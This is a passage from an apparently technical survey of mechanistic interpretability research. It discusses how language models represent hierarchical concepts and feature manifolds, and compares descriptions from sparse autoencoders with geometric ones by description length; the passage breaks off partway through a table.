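Park and colleagues' method works only at the last layer and only for words that are single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied earlier layers and multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". They used hierarchies of locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms in four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) and kept only facts that the model got right.

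To complete "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from its representation of Osaka to Japan. Sakata and colleagues approximate this step with a linear map from the activation at "Osaka" to the representation of "Japan" in a later layer. They compute the map by averaging the model's Jacobians over many examples, separately for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. They then invert the map, keeping only its strongest directions, to get a vector for "part of Japan" in the space of the earlier activations. To classify a new place, they pick the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the place's activation. They fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

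They also intervened on the model by subtracting the vector for "part of France" and adding the one for "part of Germany" at the last token of "Paris" in every layer. They counted this as a success if Germany became more likely than France, even if neither was the model's top prediction. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, next to those of a support vector machine (SVM), an ordinary linear classifier.

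| Domain | Correct parent | Correct parent, SVM | Successful interventions | Successful interventions, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68 | 55 | 67 | 58 |
| Research topics | 52 | 36 | 35 | 20 |
| Persons | 89 | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| Organizations | 93 | 72 | 57 | 35 |
| Organisms | 72 | 55 | 57 | 28 |

This is better causal evidence than the test at the last layer, because the rest of the network has to process the change. The interventions don't work equally well in all models. On a common set of examples, Qwen3 14B found the right parent for 80 percent of organisms, but interventions succeeded for only 12 percent. That model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use these linear directions to choose its answer.

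The individual errors fit poorly with the idea that a concept's vector is a sum of steps. The method correctly classified "dolphin" as a cetacean, but at the next level it classified it as a fish instead of a mammal. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, and then in Eastern Asia. If "dolphin" were the mammal vector plus further steps, identifying it as a cetacean would also identify it as a mammal. The method uses a separate map for each level, so its results can be inconsistent across levels. It can also find the right parent without the steps being perpendicular.

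Sakata and colleagues describe the hierarchy as low-dimensional, since their method works best with about 150 to 250 directions in models with 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. That is few compared with the whole space, but not compared with the number of categories. Their hierarchy of persons has at most 35 categories on one level, and the one of organizations 21. Simplices for these would need 34 and 20 dimensions. (The best number of directions comes from scores averaged over all five domains, so it may be too high for the smaller ones.)

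The evidence is mostly against a single set of directions that serves every domain, though such a set would shorten the description a good deal, in the same way as a shared direction for sex or age. Maps fitted on one domain were still fairly good at finding parents in others, but their vectors were much worse at changing the model's predictions there, and for some pairs of domains almost never changed them. Sakata and colleagues find that concepts are arranged similarly across domains even though the directions differ. They compared the clouds of concept vectors by their clusters and holes at different scales. The average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, against 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text. The comparison isn't quite even, because the concept vectors had passed through the fitted maps and an averaging step, while the nouns came straight from the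 activations.

### A tree from word counts

The previous section's explanation of the month circle extends to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". On average, the association between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between them.

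For trees in which every concept divides into two, they prove that the principal components of the resulting word vectors follow the hierarchy from coarse to fine. The first component varies only with a word's level in the tree. The next separates the two main branches, and later ones separate the smaller branches within them. Like the proof for months, this one uses a symmetry. Swapping the two branches below any concept leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so the patterns that the table of associations only rescales must follow the tree's branching.

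Nava and Wyart's main example is a hierarchy of seven words. "Organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". They fit the association between two words as 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d), where d is the number of links between them. This fit determines how the variance divides among the seven components.

| Component | What it separates | Share |
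|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (all seven words have the same sign) | 25% |
| 2 | Plants from animals | 20% |
| 3 and 4 | Flower from tree, bird from fish | 13% each |
| 5 to 7 | Mainly general from specific words | 29% in total |

If the seven words were unrelated, each component would hold 14 percent, and the first two together would hold 29 percent. The first two components of the tree hold 45 percent. For the twelve months, two components held 61 percent, compared with 17 percent for unrelated words. So a tree takes up nearly as many dimensions as it has words. It does shorten the table of similarities, because two fitted numbers reproduce the similarities on average, given the tree.

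Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on word2vec vectors with 2,048 dimensions, using many small trees sampled from WordNet, and then on Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. They report the same coarse-to-fine order in both. They conclude that the geometry Park and colleagues found is real but need not come from any mechanism for handling hierarchies.

The two papers define a concept such as "animal" differently, and whether the steps are orthogonal depends on the definition. Nava and Wyart use the vector of the single word "animal". With their fitted curve, the step from the word "animal" to the word "bird" has a cosine similarity of −0.60 with that vector, which is far from perpendicular. If "animal" instead stands for all animal words, as in Park and colleagues, and is represented here by the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", the cosine is −0.04. Word statistics can thus account for the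 orthogonal steps, but again only when combined with set inclusion.

### Categories in context

A category built from unembedding vectors can't depend on context, because those vectors are the same in every sentence, but a category represented inside the network may. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measures how context shifts the activations of about 1,000 words in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It compares each word's activation in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with its activation in prompts about one aspect of the concept, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of".

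Asking for the category moved different words in different directions and by different amounts, so it did not simply add a fixed "category" vector. The main direction of variation among the movements accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance. More concrete words tended to move in more similar directions, and words with many close neighbors in meaning tended to move less, but these correlations are modest (0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value).

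The pattern of movements is partly the same across models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between movements in one model to predict how held-out words would move in another, and the predictions were significantly better than chance. They didn't intervene on the activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether models rely on this pattern. These movements matter for an account of categories because a vector measured with one prompt, such as "Osaka is part of", may need a correction in another prompt, and the correction differs from word to word.

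## How many dictionary features one manifold replaces, and how manifolds are found

The more dictionary features a manifold replaces, the more it shortens the description. The curve for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku replaces ten features, and Goodfire's curve of rhymes with "-ore" replaces 23. These numbers depend on how a sparse autoencoder divides a manifold among its features. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways, which they call capture, shattering and dilution.

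### Three ways to cover a circle

In capture, one small group of dictionary features rebuilds the whole manifold. If the manifold has extrinsic dimension k, the group S may contain at most k features, and it has to satisfy

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold.

The sum runs over the features in S, Dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ(x) is its strength at x, and ε is the acceptable error. The group S must be the same for every point. For example, two features along the axes of a plane, with strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, exactly rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 centred at (1, 1). Each feature is active at all but one point, so the texts that activate it include almost every value on the circle.

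In shattering, each feature is active on only one stretch of the manifold. For example, twelve features could each cover a 30-degree arc of a circle centred on zero. With the best possible reconstruction of each point from its one active feature, the average squared error is 2.3 percent of the squared radius, and it falls to 0.6 percent with 24 features. The number of features depends on the manifold's size and the precision wanted, not on the manifold's extrinsic dimension.

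Dilution also divides the manifold into stretches, but several features cover each stretch. Suppose 24 features are evenly spaced around a circle and each covers an arc of 120 degrees. Eight are then active at any point, and the set of eight changes gradually around the circle. Each feature is sometimes active together with 14 of the others and never with the remaining nine.

| Way of covering the circle | Features in the example | Active at one point | Pairs of features |
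|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Active together |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | Never active together |
| Dilution | 24 | 8 | Some together, some never |

All three can preserve the circle, so we can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an autoencoder has learned. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability, because under dilution neither a single feature nor a small group of features corresponds to anything simple.

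They also prove a condition under which good reconstruction implies capture. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose that k of the directions exactly span the manifold's subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the reconstruction error is small, those k features rebuild the manifold with an error of the same order. The condition keeps other directions in the dictionary from being similar enough to those in the group to replace them. For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so any two directions must lie along lines more than 70 degrees apart. For the six dimensions of Haiku's character count, μ must be below 1/11, which requires an angle of almost 85 degrees.

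This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to ordinary autoencoders. The proof assumes an idealised encoder that selects directions one at a time by how much of the remaining error each explains, whereas a real encoder computes all the strengths in one step. The proof also allows negative strengths, which an autoencoder doesn't. If the circle in the capture example were centred on zero, its two features would need negative strengths around much of it, unless the autoencoder added a constant vector to shift the circle.

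### Forty-eight known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data with known manifolds to see which regime training produces. They took eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments), made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 active features per input.

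For each manifold, they selected the feature whose direction explained the most variance, then repeatedly added the one that explained the most of the remaining variance. They measured how well the selected features alone rebuilt the manifold's own contribution. If k features are enough to rebuild this contribution, the autoencoder has captured the manifold.

This score was highest when the autoencoder used about four active features per input. Unrelated manifolds shared features when it used fewer than that. When it used more, several redundant features were active for the same point, and the autoencoder moved into dilution. So whether a manifold appears as a compact group depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses before training.

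The best setting, four active features, is a little puzzling. The manifolds have 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four manifolds in a sum should take about ten active features. With four, each manifold gets only one on average, so a group that spans a plane can't be fully active. The peak may therefore be the best compromise rather than complete capture. When the researchers grouped features by their joint activity, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly at around 8 to 16 active features, a range that includes the expected ten.

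The test was also easier than a language model in that its 48 manifolds aren't in superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition. Their extrinsic dimensions add up to about 126, just below the 128 available. The randomly placed subspaces do overlap, however.

### Days, ages and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five designs that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features: a penalty on feature strengths, a learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU), a fixed number of active features (TopK), a fixed average number (BatchTopK), and nested dictionaries of increasing size (Matryoshka). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features. To trace the manifolds, they used sentences such as "They are 40 years old", with every age from 1 to 99, and similar sets for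 temperatures, days, years, colors, places and other concepts.

None of this produced compact capture. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features to the selected group, and it levelled off only once the number of features was well above the manifold's extrinsic dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime. In their general description of dilution, the group is often about ten times as large as the extrinsic dimension. At that rate, a circle in a plane, which has extrinsic dimension 2, would take about 20 features.

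The published curve averages over manifolds and designs, so it doesn't give a number for any one concept. The prompts may also add to the feature count. The weekday prompts vary the time of day too, and Gupta and colleagues found that Llama represents the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane, so some of the extra features could be reconstructing the hour.

To see what individual features do, Bhalla and colleagues gave the model sentences with 199 different years and plotted the strengths of the ten most relevant features in each dictionary against the year. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves. Most dictionaries contained features for the decade and features for the last digit, which became active once every ten years. Activity rose and fell smoothly, and the features were active over overlapping ranges of years.

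These features form a shorter list than one with an entry for every year, since ten features for the last digit and 20 for the decade would be enough to identify any of about 200 years. The digit features may also be active for numbers that aren't years, because GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B represent ordinary numbers partly on a circle with period 10. If so, they would have to stay in the dictionary even if a curve represented the years, and counting them as year features would overstate how many features the curve replaces.

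The researchers also compared the dictionaries with one another. Feature directions matched poorly across designs, and the features' activity on random text matched only slightly better. But the dictionaries agreed closely on the inputs for a particular manifold, which supports the researchers' explanation of why training runs produce different dictionaries.

### Can one manifold use up a dictionary?

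If a larger dictionary keeps cutting the same curve into finer pieces, the number of features per manifold has no natural limit. Rare features would suffer too, because the dictionary would have less room for them. Michaud and colleagues studied this possibility by treating training as a problem of allocation. They assume that each dictionary feature serves only one of the model's features, and that the model's features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

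Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

Here pᵢ is how often the model's i-th feature is present, nᵢ is the number of dictionary entries assigned to it, Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains (reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty), and N is the size of the dictionary. If a feature is just a direction, one entry reduces its loss as far as possible. An autoencoder with N entries would then learn the N most common features, and a larger one would learn rarer ones.

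A manifold can absorb more. Suppose the loss falls as n^−β when n entries cover a manifold, and that the i-th most common manifold is present with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The best allocation balances the gains, so that one more entry reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is larger than α, adding entries for the same manifold soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of manifolds discovered grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number discovered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary a thousand times larger multiplies the number discovered by only about 126. The most common manifold then takes up about a third of the entries, however large the dictionary is.

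A single manifold could take up most of a dictionary. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a small β and all the others plain directions. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because about 97 million entries went to the manifold.

To measure β, the researchers trained small autoencoders on artificial shapes. On a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of entries. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 entries, with β around 0.05. All the points on each of these shapes were equally far from zero. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would for a feature that varies in strength, the loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension. The autoencoder had apparently learned a set of axes, with one entry for each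 direction along each axis. A circle with this variation in distance therefore takes about four entries, whatever the size of the dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against their own worry. Real features do vary in strength, as the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral did. Also, the manifolds with the smallest β in their tests were spheres with at least five intrinsic dimensions, while most shapes researchers have found in language models have one or two.

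Their estimate of α is less convincing. They sorted the entries of two published dictionaries for Gemma by how often each is active, found that frequency falls with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred that α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, between about −0.4 and −0.3, which is in the harmless range. Neither range is secure, because an entry's frequency need not equal the frequency of a feature in the model. They also estimated α from the rate at which language models improve with size, a method they call highly speculative, and got a range of 0.07 to 0.34. The low end is slightly above the β of hollow spheres and the high end is well above it.

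The researchers also looked for direct evidence of fine tiling. If many entries tile one low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few entries had one. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 entries with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, none of those neighbours was active in 250 million tokens. Evenly spaced entries on a circle would be this similar only if there were at least 26 of them, so the result is evidence against very fine tiling of curves but doesn't rule out coarser tiling. It is weaker evidence about surfaces with many dimensions, where thousands of entries can remain well apart. In an image model, a larger share of entries had very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates.

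Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the features for the character-count manifold covered very similar ranges in each, with the ranges widening gradually at higher counts. They cite this as evidence that the runaway tiling doesn't occur in this setting. The noise in Haiku's count may help explain why. If the model's estimate is typically off by about five characters, a feature for counts of exactly 42 would add little.

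The number of features still isn't completely fixed. Gurnee and colleagues show three features that are active at around 20 to 45 characters. One responds whatever the width of the line, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly close to the end of the line. So the dictionary had split the count by a second quantity without dividing the curve more finely. A curve for the count alone can't replace the last two features, since they also carry information about the width.

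This comparison covers only one well-studied manifold, and a similar one for years or colors would show whether that manifold is typical. But together with the results for shapes of varying strength, this comparison makes the worst case look unlikely for simple curves.

### Grouping features after training

If an autoencoder has split a manifold across many features, one can try to regroup those features. The methods for this need a trained dictionary and a measure of which features belong together, but no labels.

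Engels and colleagues used the cosine similarity between feature directions, which works when neighbouring features on a curve point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that this needn't be so. In capture, the features that span a subspace may be nearly perpendicular, and in tiling, two features that cover distant parts of a circle may point in opposite directions. (Linking similar features into chains, as Engels and colleagues did, partly solves the second problem, provided that no link in the chain is missing.)

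Joint activity is an alternative. The simplest measure is the probability that one feature is active when another is. But two features can be active together for unrelated reasons. "Monday" and "cold" might often coincide because both occur in weather forecasts, and a feature that is active everywhere coincides with all the others. To separate direct links from indirect ones, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of activity is then

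p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes what remains between two features once one knows the state of all the others, and it is zero if they are then independent. With a coupling of 0.5, the odds that feature i is active are about seven times higher when feature j is active than when it isn't, and with −0.5 they are about seven times lower.

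The signs of the couplings indicate how the dictionary represents the manifold. In capture, the group is small and its couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, the group is large and its couplings are mostly negative, because an input on one stretch of the manifold can't be on the others. In dilution, the group is large and the signs are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues define these cases by counting each positive coupling in a group as +1 and each negative one as −1, then taking the average. They don't specify how close the average must be to +1 for capture or −1 for shattering.

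Their search works as follows:

1. Record which features are active on each input, ignoring their strengths.
2. Fit the couplings, with a penalty that sets weak ones to zero.
3. Divide the features into groups with strong couplings inside them, whether positive or negative.
4. Keep a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its features' strengths.

The groups from the 48 artificial manifolds reproduced all eight kinds of shape. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the simple conditional probability separated the three concepts best. Cosine similarity and the correlation between strengths failed to separate them.

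The test used only nine features and may have been unfair to cosine similarity. If the researchers chose each concept's three features by the step-by-step procedure described earlier, they favored features that each explain something the previous ones don't. Such features tend to point in different directions, which gives them low cosine similarity even when they belong to the same concept. Conditional probability also did well, so fitting an Ising model, which takes more work, has yet to show much benefit in a language model.

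Negative couplings take a lot of data to detect. If two features are independent and each is active on one token in a thousand, both will be active on about one token in a million. Showing that they co-occur less often than this requires many millions of tokens in which they are not active together. The problem grows with the size of the dictionary, since 32,768 features form about 537 million pairs.

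A dictionary could also replace directions with landmark points and describe each activation as a blend of nearby landmarks. Bhalla and colleagues rule this out for activations that carry several concepts at once, because each landmark would then stand for a combination, such as Monday at 20 degrees. Seven days and 50 temperatures would need 350 landmarks, but only 57 separate features. They also prove that no landmark can lie close to one concept's manifold if the other concept lies in a perpendicular subspace and never vanishes.

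### Testing a shape that one has in mind

Researchers who already know a concept's values can look for its manifold directly. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) turns each possible shape into a list of distances between values. If the values y run from 0 to 1, two of them are |yᵢ − yⱼ| apart on a line and 2 sin(πδ) apart on a circle, where δ is the shorter way round. New Year's Day and New Year's Eve are almost as far apart as possible on the line but next to each other on the circle. If the shape is a set of separate clusters, any two different values are 1 apart.

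The method then looks for a linear map W into a few dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as it can, by minimising

Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

over all pairs of activations. On activations held back from the fit, it computes the stress, which is the sum of the squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. The shape with the lowest stress wins.

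Tiblias and colleagues applied this to short puzzles about time. Each puzzle contained facts about three people and ended with a question such as who was born first. The table lists the shape that fit best at the end of the prompt in most of the models they tested. The models they tested came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| Values | Question | Best shape |
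|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | Who did it first? | Circle |
| Dates in the year | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters |
| Times of day | Who did it last? | Circle |
| Historical events, 1900 to 2000 | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle |
| Durations | Whose workshop ends first? | Line with logarithmic spacing |
| How often something happens | Who does it more often? | Line with logarithmic spacing |

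The first two rows use the same kind of sentence, so the shape depends on the question as well as the concept. A description that gave dates a single circle would also have to specify when the model regroups them into seasons. The logarithmic spacing is less certain because, as Tiblias and colleagues point out, the values in the dataset were also spaced logarithmically. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere fitted cities around the world better than a flat map, with a stress of about 0.10 compared with 0.14.

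Low stress shows that a linear map can project activations onto a shape, but the activations may not lie on it. If a model gave every month its own perpendicular direction, a linear map could send the twelve directions to a circle, a line or almost any other arrangement. Shuffling the labels raised the stress sharply, so the fits do reflect the values. But scores for different shapes were often close, and the researchers needed 500 resampled versions of the data to choose the best-fitting shape for each task.

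They also tested whether the models use these subspaces. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they added noise at the date in only the two dimensions the method had found. Accuracy fell, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model needs the information in those dimensions, but not that it uses the circular shape, because noise would destroy a list of separate values just as effectively. A clean circle doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Qwen2.5-3B had a cleaner circle of dates than Llama-3.2-3B, with a stress of 0.04 compared with 0.08, but it answered only 36 percent of the date questions correctly, barely better than guessing among three names, while Llama answered 81 percent correctly.

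The method requires labels and a list of candidate shapes, and it shows which of these familiar shapes fits best. Tiblias and colleagues say that it tests hypotheses and doesn't discover new geometries.

### Learning the shape from labelled values

Modell drops the requirement to name a shape in advance. His probe needs labelled values z, such as release dates, and a flexible family of smooth functions. It searches that family for a function f(z) that a linear probe can predict from the activations x, by minimising

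Σ ( f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b )²

plus penalties for large weights and for functions that bend too much. The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, as otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A further regression finds the direction uₖ in which the activations move as each function fₖ increases. Together they give the manifold:

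φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The other contents of the activation act as noise, which averages out if they are independent of z. Independence is a strong assumption for release dates. If the songs in the data tended to be older than the films, the probe could partly measure the difference between songs and films rather than time. The method also needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model.

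In Llama 2-7b, Modell fitted a curve to release dates and a surface to 17,381 places in the United States. Earlier researchers had shown that a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from this model. Modell's probe found a function of location that the model represents more precisely than latitude or longitude. When he rotated the probe's first 32 functions so that each was close to zero over most of the map, many of them corresponded to individual states.

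After this rotation, the surface looks a lot like a list again, with something close to one feature for Texas and another for Florida. The same 32 dimensions can therefore be described as a bent map or as a list of regions. The list might even be more convenient for checking whether the model can tell two states apart. Modell tested steering only for the dates, so we don't know whether the model uses the surface.

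### Features that multiply

The methods so far either group straight directions or depend on labels. Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis took a different approach in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). In the design given in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), each feature takes two weighted sums of the activation and multiplies them:

z = (l · x)(r · x).

A circle shows why products might help. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions in its plane and the circle is centred on zero, then (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)² equals the squared radius at every point. So if one product feature has l = r = v₁ and another has l = r = v₂, their sum is constant around the circle and indicates how strongly a weekday is present, whichever day it is. No weighted sum of x's coordinates can do this, because it would have to rise on one side of the circle and fall on the other.

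The autoencoder has to reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in x, and a penalty on density pushes each feature to be active on few inputs. The user doesn't have to supply labels, a number of dimensions or a named shape. The design does assume that quadratic functions are suitable building blocks. They suit circles and spheres, but a rippled curve would need several at once. A person still has to work out what each feature or combination of features means.

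### What searches without labels have found

Searches through the features of sparse autoencoders have found shapes for seven concepts in language models without using labels. Engels and colleagues found the days, months and years. In a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, which they already knew from labelled data. They also found a new group for uncertainty in scientific texts, which orders the texts by degree of measurement error or imprecision.

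The evidence for these shapes varies. Engels and colleagues showed that changing the day or month on the circle changed the model's answer. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama through temperatures and colors, and its outputs changed smoothly, but they moved between averages computed from labelled prompts, not along the groups the search found. For scientific uncertainty, they show an interpretable low-dimensional arrangement but didn't steer along it or compare it with independent ratings of the texts. They present the search as a way to generate hypotheses.

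Even if each of the seven shapes replaced 25 features, together they would replace only 175 of the 32,768 features in that dictionary, or about half a percent.

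## Whether the whole description gets shorter

Half a percent of a dictionary is a small share, but the number of features is a crude measure of length. A feature that is active at nearly every token adds more to the description than one that is active once in a million. A curve adds length too, because the description has to include where the curve lies and how far the real activations are from it. Description length measures all of these additions in bits.

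### Counting the account and its errors

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an explanation as a message. Suppose you want to send a model's activations to a friend, who must be able to rebuild them to within an agreed error. You send the dictionary once. Then, for every token, you send the numbers of the active features and their strengths. The description length is the total number of bits. If L₀ features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, a token costs at most about

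L₀(B + log₂ D).

In a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, about 65 of 25,000 features are active at a time. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

The sparsest possible dictionary has a separate entry for every text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is active for each text. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token. They seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Correctly applied, the formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are more than 1,405, so they are right that the sparsest description need not be the shortest.

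The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge, because the autoencoder explains only 93 percent of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing. This is why errors have to count. If they were free, the best account of any model would be a blank page. If the account were free and only errors counted, one could simply list every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues deal with this by comparing only accounts that meet the same error limit. The formula in *Structuring Sparsity* instead adds the bits needed to correct the errors:

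length per token = naming the active blocks + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary.

We still have to decide how much error to tolerate. For the image model DINOv3, the researchers made the activations coarser until performance on tasks began to drop. Image classification still worked after losing 20 percent of the variance, but depth estimation could lose only about 10 percent. At the 20 percent limit, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description. Larger blocks left smaller errors, but their extra coordinates lengthened the description by more than the smaller errors shortened it.

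Some evidence suggests that shorter descriptions are also easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, all with the same error. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes, while denser ones learned small specks and sparser ones learned nearly whole digits. However, this dataset is very simple.

### Storing the character count

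Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream, so this example assumes 4,096. Gurnee and colleagues described the character count with 150 average vectors, with ten features, and with a curve in six dimensions. The three descriptions require the following quantities of numbers.

| Account | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per count | 150 × 4,096 | 614,400 |
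| Ten features | 10 × 4,096 | 40,960 |
| Six axes and 150 points | 6 × 4,096 + 150 × 6 | 25,476 |

The curve description is 24 times shorter than the naive list, but only 1.6 times shorter than the feature description. Almost all of the 24-fold saving comes from the points sharing a small subspace, rather than from the curve's shape. If the 150 points were scattered at random through the same six dimensions, describing them would take exactly as many numbers. A smooth formula for the curve could replace at most the 900 coordinates, which are 3.5 percent of the total, and it would add some error.

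The factor of 1.6 is rough. The total for the features leaves out their encoders, the vectors used to read each feature's strength from an activation. Including them doubles that total to 81,920. The curve needs no separate encoders, because its axes are perpendicular and can be used for both reading and writing. But principal components describe departures from an average, and storing that average adds 4,096 numbers to the curve's total. The curve is between 1.4 and 3.2 times shorter, depending on which of these additions are counted.

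The comparison also leaves out precision and error. Haiku's estimate is too rough to distinguish 42 from 43, so coordinates precise enough to do so would waste bits. The six axes and the ten features each lose some detail, so the two descriptions may not meet the same error limit.

The directions also have to be sent only once, while positions have to be sent at every token. In a dictionary of 10 million features, naming one takes 23 bits. Two or three counting features are active at a time, so sending them with 7-bit strengths takes 61 to 91 bits. Naming the curve and giving a position and a strength takes about 37 bits. At 7 bits per number, the curve also saves about 108,000 bits of storage, and the total saved on tokens exceeds that after a few thousand tokens.

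A better code would close most of this gap. When one counting feature is active, its neighbour is likely to be active too, so once your friend knows about the first, naming the second takes only a few more bits. But your friend would need to know which features are neighbours, and that information is a good part of what the curve describes.

Demanding smaller errors favours the geometry. Suppose that features cover a circle and only one may be active at a time. Rebuilding every point to within 10 percent of the radius takes 32 features, and halving the error takes 63. With two axes and an angle, halving the error takes one more bit per token. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general result. If a concept fills a patch of a sphere in d dimensions and at most k features may be active, with k less than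 d, the number of features needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

If d features can be active at once, d features are enough. Haiku represents the count as a curve that doesn't fill its six dimensions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

### Describing the comparison with the line width

Geometry saves proportionally more in a description of what the model does with the count. A boundary head compares the count with the line width. If each can take 150 values, a table of how strongly every count matches every width has 22,500 entries. Ten features describe the count, and if ten also describe the width (an assumed number), the table shrinks to 100 entries.

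On the curve, the head shifts the count by a fixed offset before comparing. If the six dimensions consist of three sine and cosine pairs, then five numbers are enough to describe this: three frequencies, an offset and an overall strength. The real curve stretches at higher counts, so it doesn't fit this form exactly, but any linear map within six dimensions has only 36 entries. Using geometry instead of features therefore shortens this part of the description by a factor of 3 to 20. Each further boundary head adds 100 entries to the table of features but, in the ideal case, only an offset and a strength to the geometric description.

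The savings also grow faster when curves interact. Replacing n features with a curve saves storage proportional to n, but two interacting curves replace a table with n² entries.

Storing two sets of ten features takes 81,920 numbers, so a table of 100 more adds little. But nobody reads the 4,096 entries of a direction. A person names the direction and then has to learn how it affects the others, so the table makes up most of what a person has to learn.

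For a whole dictionary, the table of interactions is larger than the list of feature directions even by raw count. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, so the table would hold roughly 1,200 numbers for every one in the list, although most of the interactions would be negligible. Ayonrinde and colleagues, who worry about the same growth, argue that an interpretable account needs features that people can understand separately, so that explaining each one is enough to explain several together. Counting features don't fully meet this condition, because knowing that the feature for "35 to 55 characters so far" is active helps little in predicting the next newline unless one also knows the line width. The geometric account keeps this dependence but describes it only once.

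### The same sums for weekdays

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, describing seven vectors by a centre, two axes and seven angles takes 12,295 numbers. Listing the vectors separately takes 28,672, or 2.3 times as many.

Covering the variance outside the circle's plane means adding up to four more axes, each with a coordinate for every day.

| Axes | Numbers | Times shorter than seven vectors |
|---|---|---|
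| 2 | 12,295 | 2.3 |
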